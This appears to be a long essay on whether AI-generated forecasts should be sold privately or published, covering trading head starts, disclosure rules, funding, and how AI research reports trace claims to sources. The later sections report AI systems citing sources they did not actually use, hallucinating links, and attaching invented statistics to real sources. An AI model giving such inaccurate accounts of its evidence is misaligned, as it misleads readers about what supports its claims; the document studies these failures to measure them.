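People who trade on private forecasts can reasonably argue that they still make some of their information public, because their trades move prices that anyone can see. Katona and colleagues trace this idea to the economist Friedrich Hayek, who in 1945 described the market as a way of combining knowledge scattered across society. The argument is strongest for prediction markets, where the price is itself a probability that anyone can read for free.

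The satellite study gives this defence some support, but only over the long run. The average effect on price discovery was zero, but in later years, as more investors adopted data of this kind, prices gradually began to reflect it sooner. Competition between sellers did not quickly end buyers' advantage. A rival vendor, Orbital Insight, only began selling car counts in mid-2015, more than four years after RS Metrics, and investors who bought from both could trade even more profitably than those who bought from one.

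Individual investors couldn't simply copy the short sellers, because the public sees short-selling figures only twice a month, after a significant delay. Regulators can shorten such delays. In October 2023 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted a rule meant to make short selling more transparent, though Katona and colleagues caution that such disclosure may distort markets in other ways.

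Alexander estimates that general models are only about six months behind the specialists, so AI forecasts should spread faster than car counts did, at least when they don't depend on exclusive data. In a large, well-informed market, a private forecast may offer no advantage. Harford notes that AI systems forecast interest-rate decisions about as well as the market does, so a seller has little to offer there, and keeping the forecast private does the public little harm.

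A deeper limit comes from an argument the economists Grossman and Stiglitz made in 1980. If prices immediately reflected everything that anyone could learn from expensive data, nobody could earn back its cost, so nobody would buy it. Prices therefore have to stay somewhat wrong for long enough to reward the people who pay for the data. A small, brief error may be enough to cover the cost of an $8 forecast. If the data costs hundreds of thousands of dollars a year, the error has to be larger or last longer, and other investors lose money in the meantime.

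Prices also leave out most of what a planner needs. Suppliers who see a retailer's share price fall can't tell from the price whether the shops are empty or the company has lost a lawsuit. So the defence works fairly well for a simple question on a busy prediction market, but poorly when the signal is expensive, nobody trades on the question, or the reader needs the reasons.

### Do published forecasts favour those best able to act?

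Publishing a forecast reduces fast traders' advantage over slow ones, though it doesn't remove it. A hedge fund's software can trade on a public forecast in a fraction of a second, long before a pensioner has read it. But many fast traders will see the forecast at the same moment and compete to use it, so the price adjusts quickly, and a pensioner who trades the next morning gets roughly a fair price. If the forecast is sold privately, the pensioner might keep buying at the wrong price for weeks. Publication can therefore leave the slowest traders much better off than they would be with no information, unless paying clients see the forecast first.

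In the US, the SEC acted on similar reasoning in 2000 when it introduced Regulation Fair Disclosure, which aimed to stop companies from warning Wall Street professionals about their results before telling small investors. But the rule covers only what companies disclose about themselves, so a vendor that counts cars in satellite images, or an AI forecaster that estimates next quarter's sales from public sources, can still choose its customers.

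For productive uses, the gold study is evidence against the objection. The large mining companies had more geologists and more money to act on the maps, yet the junior companies gained more in proportion. One plausible reason is that the large companies could pay for their own surveys, so a public map added less to what they knew, while a junior might otherwise have had nothing comparable. Public forecasts could likewise help a small charity with no analysts proportionally more than a ministry that already employs them.

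But the juniors were still exploration companies that knew how to read the images and could raise money to drill. Nagaraj's result is not evidence that public maps help people who can't use them, and a tenants' group that reads a good forecast of next year's rents may not be able to do much about it. Harford adds that a scenario exercise is valuable partly because it makes experts and decision makers think through the possibilities together. Someone who reads only the resulting probability misses that. An organisation with the staff to rework a published forecast for its own situation will get more from it than a reader who has just the number.

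Publishing a forecast can also leave some people worse off. Suppose that half the farmers in a valley own fields that do well in wet years, and the other half own fields that do well in dry years. Before anyone knows the weather, they can insure one another by trading claims on their crops. If a perfect forecast arrives first, the unlucky half's claims are worthless. Hirshleifer showed that under these conditions, with no production, cautious people would pay the forecaster to keep quiet. The problem disappears if they trade before the forecast comes out, which Hirshleifer thought was more realistic. But it could still arise with an AI forecast of floods in particular towns several years ahead. Residents would have time to build defences, but those without long-term insurance might no longer be able to buy it.

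### Which forecasts are worth publishing

The case for publication is strongest when many people could do something useful with the forecast. Suppose a supplier is considering a new production line to serve one large retailer. The line costs $1 million. It will bring in $1.3 million if the retailer survives and nothing if it doesn't. If the supplier puts the chance of failure at 10%, the line is worth $1.17 million on average and the supplier builds it. If a good forecast puts the chance at 30%, the line is worth only $910,000, and the supplier saves $90,000 on average by not building it. Nobody has to lose $90,000 for that to happen. A short seller with the same forecast makes money only from whoever holds or buys the shares. When the forecaster sells to the short seller alone, the supplier goes ahead and builds. (Publication has its own danger here, because a gloomy forecast could scare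 off lenders and help to bring about the failure.)

Publishing a forecast that is useful only for trading creates no new wealth, but it can protect people like the individual investors who bought shares in retailers with empty car parks. A company could instead sell such forecasts to hedge funds and use the income to produce public forecasts on other subjects. The people on the other side of the funds' trades would then unknowingly pay for much of the public forecasting.

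Selling forecasts privately is harmless in some cases. A hospital that buys a forecast of its own admissions next winter deprives no one by keeping it private, and few others would want it. The same may often be true when Mantic's customers ask about their own supply chains, though less so when they ask about a competitor.

A company that doesn't know which sort of forecast it is selling can ask a customer how much it would pay for a forecast that nobody else will receive, and how much it would pay to commission the same forecast if it became public the same day. The difference is roughly the positional value. A hedge fund might offer $300,000 for the exclusive version and almost nothing for the public one, while a hospital would offer about the same for both. The public price will tend to be somewhat too low, since customers may hope that somebody else will pay. Even so, a company whose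 clients all answer like the hedge fund could not keep its income if it published its forecasts, so somebody else would have to pay for the public version.

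## Releasing forecasts openly: timing, exceptions and funding

A company that promises to publish its forecasts can still favour some people over others. It might publish only the dull ones, show clients the numbers a day early, or quietly delete forecasts that proved wrong. The details of the release determine how much of this it can do.

### From registered question to track record

The company registers its questions by posting them publicly before it runs the system. Each entry gives the exact wording, the closing date, the source that will settle the answer and the forecast's release time. "Will the retailer file for bankruptcy in a US court by June 30, 2027?" leaves much less room for dispute than the vaguer "Will the retailer fail?", because people could argue afterwards about whether a partial rescue counts as failure.

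Registration also makes the company commit to publishing a forecast before it knows whether the forecast is worth money. Without a register, a company could publish the forecasts that agree with the market and sell the ones that don't.

After the system answers, the company saves the probability, the reasoning, the model version and the time in a file. To show later that nobody changed the file, the company can immediately publish its cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint that changes completely if any character in the file does. A probability has only about a hundred likely values, so a trader could try to learn the forecast early by hashing each value and looking for a match. Adding a long random string to the file prevents this.

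At the announced time, the forecast goes to everyone at once, on a web page and in a free machine-readable feed that a small newsroom can use to set up automatic alerts. If the company also sold a faster feed, it would be selling a private signal again. The US Department of Labor had a similar problem with its "lock-ins", where reporters read new statistics in a closed room before the release. *Drift Begone! Release Policies and Preannouncement Informed Trading* (Kurov, Sancetta and Wolfe, 2022) reports that news agencies could send the figures from the room to high-speed traders at the exact release time, while most people waited for a slower website. The department ended the lock-ins in 2020.

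The company's own traders, if it has any, have to wait too. Otherwise the in-house trading desk becomes the first private customer.

When the questions resolve, the company publishes its scores. A common measure is the Brier score, the square of the difference between the probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't). Lower is better. A forecast of 35% scores 0.42 if the event happens and 0.12 if it doesn't. Everyone scores well on easy questions, so the company should publish its score next to that of a market or another forecaster on the same questions. Forethought recommends publishing where these systems perform well and poorly, because people who trust them too much will make bad decisions. It also suggests that a tool for rating public figures track who makes interesting claims and who deletes old ones, so that the ratings don't reward blandness, and both checks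 would work on forecasters too.

The last part of the procedure is a public log that lists each withheld forecast's general subject, the reason for withholding it, the number of people who have seen it and the date of its next review. A hash of each forecast lets outsiders score it later. The company should decide what to withhold when it registers the questions, because a late decision can reveal the answer. If it publishes failure forecasts for nine banks and then decides to withhold the tenth, depositors will assume that the tenth bank is likely to fail.

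### A two-second head start

The University of Michigan surveys American households to produce its Index of Consumer Sentiment, which can move the whole stock market. Until July 2013, the news company Thomson Reuters sent the index to about a dozen high-speed trading firms at 9:54:58 a.m. and to its ordinary subscribers at 9:55:00. The university posted it for everyone at 10:00. *Early peek advantage?* (Hu, Pan and Wang, 2017) examined 54 of these releases from January 2009 to June 2013, using the prices of S&P 500 futures, which are contracts that track the main American share index.

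In the first second, traders exchanged an average of 2,855 contracts, compared with 87 in an ordinary second. On days with bad news, the price fell by about 0.10% in that second, and 89% of the fall came in the first 200 milliseconds. The price did not move significantly further just after 9:55:00, so the public traded at a price that already reflected the news.

To test whether the head start caused this, Hu and colleagues looked at two similar indices that went to everyone at once. Prices kept drifting for several seconds after those releases, and they did the same after the Michigan index once Thomson Reuters ended the early release. The fastest traders would have beaten the public anyway, and the head start apparently made them compete with one another first.

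Some people still lost money. Anyone with an old offer in the market at 9:54:58 might have sold for too little or paid too much. Hu and colleagues estimate that the fast traders made at most $21,208 from such offers at a typical release. But a dozen firms paying $6,000 a month each would have spent $72,000 a month on a service covering two releases of the index, so they presumably expected to make money elsewhere too. The estimate leaves out other markets and people who happened to place an order in that fifth of a second.

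The reassuring result also depends on other investors knowing when to stay away. Many traders did withdraw, and the number of contracts on offer near the current price fell from 11,417 at 9:50 to 3,912 just before the early release. They may only have been avoiding the scheduled announcement, since offers were about as scarce before releases without a head start. Parloff (2013), in *The challenge of cracking down on ‘insider trading lite’*, writes that the two-second service was far from common knowledge and that Thomson Reuters disclosed it in a link under a drop-down menu. Because the head start was so short, traders who stayed away for the 9:55:00 announcement also avoided the early release without having to know about it.

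A secret or week-long head start could do much more harm. Investors can't avoid trading during a head start they don't know about, and few can stop trading for a week. A head start also harms more people when it has only one buyer, because that buyer can trade slowly and keep the price wrong for longer. If a dozen firms bought it, each would have to trade immediately or lose out to the others.

British official statistics come closer to the secret case. Ministers, advisers and officials used to receive some figures 24 hours early, and more than 100 people were on the list for some of the data. Kurov and colleagues found that before three important announcements, including inflation, the pound began moving in the right direction about half an hour before the release. On average, this early movement made up about 42% of the total price movement. It weakened significantly after the early access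 ended in July 2017, which suggests that somebody had been trading on leaked figures with people who had no reason to suspect it.

### What the law requires

In July 2013 Thomson Reuters agreed to stop the two-second release while New York's Attorney General, Eric Schneiderman, investigated. He relied on the Martin Act, a state law that can prohibit unfair business practices without proof of intent to defraud. Federal insider-trading law didn't apply because, as Parloff explains, it treats trading on superior information as fraud only if the trader breaches a duty of trust, and Thomson Reuters had paid the university for the right to distribute the index. An employee who secretly traded on the index before its release would have broken the law, although the company could sell the same information.

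The agreement left the five-minute head start for ordinary subscribers in place. Parloff wondered how the Attorney General would explain why 300 seconds was acceptable and 302 was not. One possible answer is that subscribers knew about their advantage over the public, but many didn't know that other customers had an advantage over them. The campaign continued into 2014. *Business Wire Curbs Licenses In Nod To 'Insider Trading 2.0'* (Brush, 2014) reports that Business Wire, which distributes company announcements, stopped licensing direct feeds to high-speed traders that year.

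Regulation FD, the federal rule against selective disclosure, is stricter but narrower. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *General rule regarding selective disclosure*, a company that issues securities may not give important unpublished information about itself only to brokers, fund managers or shareholders who are likely to trade on it. If it does so on purpose, it must tell the public at the same time. If it does so by accident, it must tell the public promptly. The rule exempts disclosures to people who owe the company a duty of trust, such as its lawyers, and to people who expressly agree to keep the information confidential. For official statistics, *Statistical Policy Directive 3*, from the US Office of Management and Budget (OMB), aims to prevent early access to figures that could move markets. It also keeps the figures separate from political comment. Since OMB (2024) amended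 it, executive-branch employees must wait thirty minutes after a release before commenting publicly, down from an hour.

Neither rule normally binds an AI forecaster, so in the US, releasing forecasts to everyone at once is mostly voluntary. However, a state law like New York's might apply if the company hides a head start.

### How much a delay gives away

Some companies may want to sell a forecast first and publish it later. How much value is left for the public depends on how quickly the forecast loses its value. Suppose, for illustration, that the value still to be gained from a forecast halves every 10 days as news arrives and other people reach the same conclusion. A buyer with *d* days of exclusive use then gets 1 − 2^(−*d*/10) of the total value. That is about 7% for one day and 87.5% for 30 days, by which time the remaining value has halved three times.

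| Time for the value to halve | Captured in 1 day | Captured in 7 days | Captured in 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 50% | 99% | Nearly 100% |
| 10 days | 7% | 38% | 87.5% |
| 1 year | 0.2% | 1.3% | 5.5% |

A single delay for every forecast therefore makes little sense. A month's delay hardly affects the value of a forecast of a town's population in 2040, but it removes almost all the value of a forecast of next week's interest-rate decision. A company can estimate the halving time from its archive by checking how quickly market prices or other forecasters moved towards its earlier forecasts.

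The formula assumes that the buyer can use the advantage only gradually, as a manufacturer might when renegotiating contracts one by one. A trader in a large market can often use most of it immediately. Two seconds of exclusive access were enough to capture nearly all the value of the Michigan index, so for anything easily tradable, even one exclusive day may capture close to 100% of the forecast's value. The formula also leaves out the harm that delay does to planners. A supplier who must decide within 20 days gets nothing from a forecast that arrives after 30.

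A delay is also easy to bypass if paying customers can republish what they receive. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) put its whole real-time catalogue under an open licence on October 1, 2025, according to ECMWF's *Open Data Roadmap*. It publishes 25 km forecasts for free, including some from its AI model, and planned to add its 9 km forecasts later in 2026 with a two-hour delay, as Meteorological Technology International reported. But the licence allows anyone to redistribute the data, and Open-Meteo announced in *ECMWF transitions to open data* that it would offer the 9 km forecasts without additional delay. This is good for the public, but a company that depends on selling a head start would need a contract that forbids republication. Such a contract is hard to enforce when the product is a single number, which a client can easily pass on in conversation.

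### Forecasts that should wait

Some forecasts change what they predict. A warning about an epidemic may persuade people to take precautions, so that the epidemic never comes and the forecast looks wrong. A forecast that a bank might fail can instead make failure more likely, because depositors withdraw their money. In an invented example, a bank has a 4% chance of failing if nobody publishes a forecast, and each percentage point in a published forecast adds 0.6 points to the risk. If the forecaster publishes 4%, the true chance becomes 6.4%. Only a forecast of 10% is accurate once published, since 4 + (0.6 × 10) = 10. A forecaster who publishes 10% will therefore have an excellent record on such questions while making failure two and a half times as likely.

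For an epidemic, the usual remedy is to publish a conditional forecast, such as the number of cases if people change nothing. This also helps with scoring, though AI systems have been weaker at conditional questions. For the bank, it may be better to give the forecast to a regulator who can arrange support, and publish it once the danger has passed. Britain's statistics rules allow a comparable exception when someone needs the figures early "to act or make a decision in the public interest" (quoted by Kurov and colleagues). Under it, a few people at the Bank of England have received inflation and labour-market figures early when the official release was due shortly before an interest-rate decision.

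Exceptions tend to grow. Ten or eleven people had early access to Britain's GDP figures from 2006 to 2009. By 2015, around 50 did. This is a good reason for the public log to include the number of recipients.

Other forecasts could guide an attacker, for example by ranking electricity substations by how long a city would lose power if each one failed. The operators could use the same ranking to decide where to put spare transformers, but they need time to move them. Researchers who find a software flaw often give the developer a fixed period to repair it before they publish. A forecaster could likewise give the people who need to act a fixed period before publication, if they are few and easy to reach.

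Withholding such a forecast achieves little if an attacker can buy an equivalent from another company for $8. Withholding works better when the forecast relies on hard-to-get data or answers a question the attacker wouldn't have thought to ask. The exception also has to stay narrow. For example, Bright Line Watch's prosecution forecasts could help an official who wants to damage a rival, but withholding them would leave millions of voters less prepared, and the official could still ask the same question privately.

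### Can people rely too much on a public forecast?

*Social value of public information* (Morris and Shin, 2002) gives a more general argument for caution. In its model, each person wants their actions to match both the truth and what everyone else does. An investor, for example, cares about a company's prospects and about what other investors will pay for its shares. Everyone sees the same public signal, and each person also has a private one. Because the public signal is a better guide to what others will do, people give it more weight than its accuracy justifies, and its errors affect what everyone does.

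Let α be the precision of the public signal (one divided by the variance of its error), β the precision of each private signal, and *r* the weight that people put on matching others, between 0 and 1. The weight they give to the public signal is then

α / (α + (1 − *r*)β).

If both signals are equally precise and people care only about the truth (*r* = 0), they give the public signal a weight of 50%. If *r* is 0.75, they give it 80%. In this model, one person's gain from matching others is another's loss, so social welfare depends only on how close people's actions are to the truth.

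Svensson (2006) replied in *Social Value of Public Information* that the model mostly supports openness. Making the public signal more precise reduces welfare only if α/β is below (2*r* − 1)(1 − *r*), which is never more than 1/8. When *r* is 0.75 and β is 1, people's average squared error is 1 without any public signal. The error rises to 1.33 with a public signal one-eighth as precise as the private ones, returns to 1 when the public signal is half as precise, and falls to 0.68 when it is equally precise. Svensson considered it extremely unlikely that a central bank's information would be eight times noisier than an individual's. The same is probably true of a good AI forecaster and an ordinary reader, although a specialist may know much more than either about a narrow subject.

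Morris, Shin and Tong, in *Social Value of Public Information*, accepted these conclusions but added two qualifications. First, if people care almost entirely about matching one another, a public signal has to be nearly as precise as private information to be better than none (90% as precise when *r* is 0.95). Second, the original model assumes that the public and private signals have independent errors. When both reflect the same mistaken conventional wisdom, a central bank can sometimes do better by publishing a less precise estimate that doesn't share the mistake. Svensson answered that publishing the best estimate was still better under assumptions he considered sensible. James and Lawler (2007), in *Optimal Policy Intervention and the Social Value of Public Information*, found that the case against publication becomes considerably stronger if the central bank can also act on its information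 directly, which most forecasting companies can't do.

Shared mistakes seem the more serious concern for AI forecasts, because the systems read many of the same articles as their users. They may also read articles and market prices that their own earlier forecasts have influenced. Morris and colleagues warn that a central bank that shapes the market's beliefs too successfully will see "merely its own reflection" when it looks to the market for information. Publishing forecasts from several companies side by side, as Bright Line Watch does, at least shows readers when the forecasts differ. This helps less if all the companies use the same model.

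### Who pays for a public forecast

Published forecasts are hard to charge for. Grossman and Stiglitz's 1980 argument applies, since a trader gains nothing by paying for a forecast that the price already reflects. People who don't trade may value the forecast, but each can wait for someone else to pay. *Bloomberg terminals for the rest of us* adds that forecasting has struggled to find customers even without this problem. Powerful people dislike having their own predictions scored, a good average record means little to someone making one high-stakes decision, and the questions organisations care about most tend to be specific and secret.

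AI has made forecasts cheap to produce. Updating forecasts on 200 questions every week, at $8 per update, would cost about $83,000 a year, although people would still have to write the questions and settle disputes about the answers. Grants can cover sums like this. Open Philanthropy, a large grant-maker now called Coefficient Giving, has supported Metaculus and the Forecasting Research Institute. A grant-maker usually has no reason to want the forecasts early, but it may stop funding the work after a few years.

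A public contract can last longer. ECMWF is an intergovernmental body that its member states finance, and it charges users only for services such as delivering large volumes of data, not for the data itself. The main risk with AI forecasts is political, because a government that pays for forecasts about its own policies may want to see them first or stop paying when they are embarrassing. A contract can set the questions and the funding for several years and deny the government early access except in cases recorded in the public log.

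An outside organisation can sponsor a question, paying for a forecast that everyone will receive. The hedge fund Bridgewater has sponsored public forecasting contests on Metaculus, partly to find recruits. Because sponsors choose the subjects, questions that matter mainly to poor people may go unfunded. Sponsors could also word a question to get a convenient answer, or cancel it when they dislike the result. Registration makes both harder, provided the sponsor cannot withdraw a question after the system has answered it.

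The Michigan survey shows that sponsors may keep paying even if they can't sell early access. Thomson Reuters paid the university about $1 million a year, and a university spokesman told the Los Angeles Times (*Early release of economic data to high-speed traders upsets some*) that the research wouldn't happen without sponsors, who had received early results since 1946. But Bloomberg, which took over as sponsor in January 2015, agreed not to sell early access for at least five years, and other companies could co-sponsor the survey on the same terms (Beaujon, 2014). However, a famous index brings its distributor publicity and customers, and a new series of AI forecasts might not.

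Paid private work can also subsidise open work. The three companies that supply Bright Line Watch's public page all have commercial businesses. This does least harm when clients buy answers with little positional value, such as the hospital's forecast of its own admissions. It is riskier when hedge funds provide most of the income, because the company then has a reason to keep its most surprising forecasts off the public list.

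Forethought itself suggests a product of this riskier kind. Its proposed reliability tracker would check whether public figures and organisations had told the truth and kept their promises, so that dishonesty had worse consequences for them. One of its ideas for a first product is to assess companies' statements and sell the results to finance companies that may trade on them. These customers can pay, and if they sell shares in companies that mislead people, the falling share price punishes those companies. But until the assessments became public, small investors would keep trusting the misleading companies, and some would buy the shares that the customers were selling. Publishing each assessment after a short delay would help small investors only if the customers hadn't finished trading by then. It would be safer to charge for something other than early access, such as extra analysis of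 assessments that are already public.

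## Building outputs that can be traced to their sources

Publishing a report gives everyone the same text, but readers still have to decide how much of it to believe. *When fluency outpaces provenance*, an article on health misinformation, separates three questions about a cited source: whether it exists, whether it supports the particular claim, and whether it is good enough for what the reader plans to do. A list of references usually helps only with the first, so even a long one isn't enough to make a report's claims traceable.

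### Four levels of traceability

FutureSearch's answer on colds included the claim that a trial of germicidal ultraviolet light found no significant reduction in infections. A tool could back up that claim at any of four levels.

| Level | What the reader gets | What the reader still has to do |
|---|---|---|
| List of links | 212 sources at the end, including the trial | Work out which source goes with the claim |
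| Citation per claim | A link to the trial directly after the claim | Find the relevant passage |
| Quoted passage per claim | The sentence that reports the result, with a link to its place in the paper | Judge whether it supports the claim in context |
| Full chain | The passage, the results table behind it and the trial's original data | Judge whether the trial was any good |

Some products already provide quoted passages. Anthropic's Citations feature, for example, gives developers the exact position of the cited text in a document. A log of the system's actions cannot replace these passages. *From Fluent to Verifiable* (2026) argues that each key claim should link to specific evidence, because a log may record that an agent opened a paper without recording which claims the paper supports.

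### A pipeline that checks its own claims

A tool that quotes a passage for each claim can work like this:

1. **Retrieve.** The tool splits documents into short passages, selects the ones that best match the question, and saves dated copies.
2. **Draft.** A language model writes claims that each state one fact. "Refitting buildings is expensive and the evidence is mixed" becomes two claims.
3. **Attach.** The model links each claim to the passages it used.
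4. **Check.** A second model sees only the claim and its passages, and decides whether they fully support it.
5. **Drop or flag.** If a claim fails, the tool searches again, deletes the claim, or keeps it with a visible warning.

Flagging is often safer than deleting, because a claim that is hard to source may be an important caveat.

In large research systems, several agents pass information to one another and can lose a citation at each step. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan and colleagues, 2026) traced errors through three open-source deep-research systems, which search the web at length and write cited reports. In one of them, Nvidia's AI-Q, searcher agents collect material, researcher agents turn it into notes, and an orchestrator agent writes the report. An automated judge compared sampled sentences from each agent with the material that agent had received. It found mistakes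 in 3.8% of the snippets copied from single documents, but in 70.8% of the sentences in the researcher agents' notes.

Even so, 84.7% of the errors in AI-Q's final reports started with the orchestrator. About three in ten of the orchestrator's errors were hallucinations, meaning its input did not fully support the sentence. In the others, it had relied on uncited material, left out the citation, or kept only some of the sources the sentence needed.

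Hirsch and colleagues then tried two simple repairs on 50 questions. One gave the orchestrator the original snippets instead of the notes, and the other told it not to use uncited information. With either repair, the share of claims fully supported by their citations rose from 64.5% to about 70%, and the reports' overall quality scores stayed about the same. The gain is not much larger than the standard errors of about four points, so some of it may be chance.

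Dead links are easier to fix. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, 2026) introduces a tool that tests whether a link opens and, if not, whether the Wayback Machine, a public web archive, ever saved the page. When GPT-5.1 could use this tool while answering, its share of dead links fell from 16.0% to 0.6%. Two other models also ended up below 1%, but a smaller model kept proposing links that the tool had already rejected. The tool couldn't classify 10–20% of links, often because of paywalls or blocks on automated visitors.

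Checking whether sources support the claims costs more. For a similar sentence-by-sentence check, Forethought assumes five model calls per sentence. Checking an hour's reading, or about 600 sentences, would then cost at least $1 and perhaps tens or hundreds of dollars, depending on the model. Checking a 100-sentence report would cost a sixth of that. A company that sells answers for $8 could easily afford the low end but not the high end.

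### Following a claim to the original data

A quoted passage may itself repeat a claim from another source. *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study by the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC, gives an example. Journalists at Radio France asked Google's Gemini whether Elon Musk had given a Nazi salute. Gemini attributed part of its answer to a Wikipedia page but didn't link to it. That page attributed the claim to "some media outlets" and cited a paywalled Le Monde article, so a reader could not find out where the claim had started.

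Forethought has sketched a system called provenance tracing for following such chains automatically. The system breaks documents into single claims and labels each one as new or repeated, and as fact or opinion. It then follows the citations backwards to build a tree, and estimates likely connections where an author cites nothing. It scores the reliability of each source, looking for conflicts of interest, circular citations and groups of authors who prop up one another's claims. A public database stores the assessments of commonly cited sources, and people can endorse or dispute individual links in a chain. A reader who taps on a claim sees the tree or a one-screen summary of why the claim seems reliable or contested.

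Forethought sees no obvious technical barrier to building this now, but warns that errors could accumulate as models work on the output of other models. If a system identifies each link in a chain correctly 95% of the time, it gets a four-link chain entirely right about 81% of the time. At 80% per link, that falls to about 41%. The system is also hard to start because it is most useful once it covers a lot of material. Forethought suggests building useful parts first, such as a version of Wikipedia that records where each claim came from. A small company could do something similar by tracing only the three or four claims that matter most to a report's conclusion.

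Some chains will end in AI-generated text. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) put 712 questions about politics, health and the environment to four AI search engines and ran the pages they cited through a tool that detects such text. The tool classed about 16% of the distinct sources as AI-generated. The detector can be wrong, and an AI-generated page can still report real data, but an auditor should follow the chain to a measurement, a document or a witness.

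### Citation recall and precision

*Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines* (Liu, Zhang and Liang, 2023) defines two measures of how well citations support the claims attached to them. *Citation recall* is the share of claims needing a source that are fully supported by their citations. *Citation precision* is the share of citations that support their claims.

Suppose a report contains 10 factual claims and 12 citations. The citations fully support 6 of the claims, so recall is 6/10, or 60%. Nine of the citations support their claims, so precision is 9/12, or 75%.

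A citation that supports only part of a sentence counts towards precision if the sentence's citations together support all of it and none does so alone. Liu and colleagues give the example of a sentence that says cycling improves cardiovascular health and lowers cholesterol. If one source supports the claim about cardiovascular health and another supports the claim about cholesterol, both citations count. If nothing supports the claim about cholesterol, the citation for cardiovascular health doesn't count.

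*DEEPRUBRIC* (2026), a method for training research agents, uses a looser rule. Its AI judge is told to count a citation towards precision even if it supports only some key points of the claim. If two of the three failed citations in the example above support part of their claims, this rule raises precision from 75% to 92% without any change to the report.

A company can also improve its scores by having its tool delete unsupported claims. If the three failed citations are all attached to the four unsupported claims, deleting those claims raises both recall and precision to 100%, but the report loses 40% of its claims, some of which might have been true and important. The scores also don't reflect whether the sources are right, so a report that faithfully cites a bad study can have perfect scores.

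### Testing whether the system used its sources

A citation can support a claim even if the model didn't use the cited source to produce it. For example, a model asked for the capital of Germany may recall "Berlin" from its training and then cite any passage that agrees. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) call this post-rationalization in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*. Their definition of *citation faithfulness* requires that the system retrieved the document, that the document supports the claim, and that the document influenced what the system wrote. A system that writes its answer first and looks for references afterwards can't meet this definition, even if every reference supports its claim.

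Traceability matters most when the reader can't easily judge the answer. Someone who sees three studies cited will assume that the conclusion would have been different if the studies had found something else. If the model would have written the same thing anyway, the citations are much weaker evidence that it weighed the research.

Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, tested for this using Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open-weight model. They gave the model a question and five passages, and it wrote an answer with one citation per sentence. They then copied four consecutive words from a sentence in the answer to the end of a passage the model hadn't cited for that sentence, and ran the question again with the originally cited passage still included. If the citation moved to the altered passage, the model had apparently matched words rather than meaning.

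In one case, the model correctly answered that Heath Ledger played the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article about Ledger. After the researchers added "Heath Ledger plays the" to a plot summary of a Batman cartoon, the model gave the same answer but cited that summary instead.

The citation moved in about 14–15% of cases on two sets of questions with Wikipedia passages, 9.1% on a third set, and 2.9% on a set with other web pages. The planted words must have caused the change, because without them the model's input was identical to the original, so it gave the same answer and citations.

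Wallat and colleagues had reported much higher rates, up to 57%, in an earlier version of the experiment with a larger model. In one test, they planted words in passages that the answer already cited for something else, and the model cited those passages 55% of the time. Such a figure can mislead, because when Khan and Bhuyan ran a similar test with nothing planted, the model cited the passage every time because it had cited it before.

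Khan and Bhuyan acknowledge that a model citing a passage with the planted words may just be following the instruction to answer from the passages, since that passage now contains part of the claim. The test can also miss unfaithful citations, since a model that answered from memory might cite the same suitable passage both times. The one-in-seven figure therefore measures how easily citations move, and the share of unfaithful citations could be higher or lower. The researchers also tested three search agents trained from the same model by rewarding correct answers. None cited more faithfully, and one did slightly worse, although the experiment could have missed differences of less than about seven percentage points.

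### How often citations fail

Links usually work, at least in the best systems. Rao and colleagues tested ten models and research agents, mostly from 2025, and found that 5–18% of the links didn't open and 3–13% had apparently never existed.

Working links are a poor guide to whether the page supports the claim. Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Cited but Not Verified*, drew on 130 research questions to test 14 models as deep-research agents. They checked whether each link opened, and used an AI judge to decide whether the page was on the right topic and whether it supported the facts in the claim. These are the results for six of the models:

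| Model | Link opens | Page is on topic | Page supports the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 98.3% | 92.3% | 58.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.2% | 83.9% | 54.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |

The true rates of support may be somewhat higher, because Onweller and colleagues applied a citation at the end of a passage to all the uncited sentences before it, including some that the model's citation may not apply to. All these models now have successors, but newer models don't always cite better. Claude Opus 4.5 did better than Opus 4.6, and GPT-5.2 did better than GPT-5.4.

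As the limit on searches and other tool calls rose from 2 to 150, the share of citations that supported their claims fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6. A report with 212 sources therefore isn't necessarily better supported than one with 20. Onweller and colleagues suspect that models mix up facts when they combine many sources.

Overall quality scores can hide poor sourcing. In tests by Hirsch and colleagues, citation recall was 58.7% for AI-Q, 28.5% for MS-Agent and 7.1% for TrajectoryKit, which runs on a much smaller model. Yet TrajectoryKit's reports scored about as well for quality as MS-Agent's, even though TrajectoryKit often attached an invented but precise statistic to a real source.

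Results also depend heavily on how strictly support is defined. *OpenBioRQ* (2026), a test on unsolved biomedical questions, examined 4,649 citations to real papers. Of these, 37.4% fully supported the claim, 46.7% partly supported it, and 15.9% were to the wrong paper. A vendor could describe the same results as 37% or 84% support, depending on whether it counts partial support.

Two audits of Google's AI Overviews, the AI-written answers above its search results, differ for similar reasons. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, 2026) collected answers to trending searches, about half of them on sport, in March and April 2026. Of 98,020 claims, 11.0% had no support in the cited pages, including 4.1% that conflicted with a page or on which the pages disagreed. *Does the Citation Matter?* (Agnoli, Barna and colleagues, 2026) submitted 3,611 health questions in September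 and estimated that 56.7% of the cited statements had support, with a 95% confidence interval of 45% to 69%. Of all statements, 20.8% were factual but had no citation.

The health questions were harder, and the test was stricter. Xu and colleagues counted a statement as supported if any page cited in the answer supported it, while Agnoli and colleagues checked only the pages cited for that statement. The second test is closer to what a reader does when clicking on a citation. Agnoli and colleagues also found that answers to high-risk questions were more likely to have no citations (17.6%, against 6.4% for low-risk questions).

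In the health audit, Agnoli and colleagues scored answers against criteria written by physicians and found almost no correlation between accuracy and citation support. Answers without citations scored about as well as answers with them. Gemini may have written many answers from memory and added sources afterwards, but the researchers couldn't test this. They note that outdated or incomplete web pages could produce the same pattern. *When fluency outpaces provenance* reports that SourceCheckup, an earlier test of medical answers, also found that valid links did not guarantee full support.

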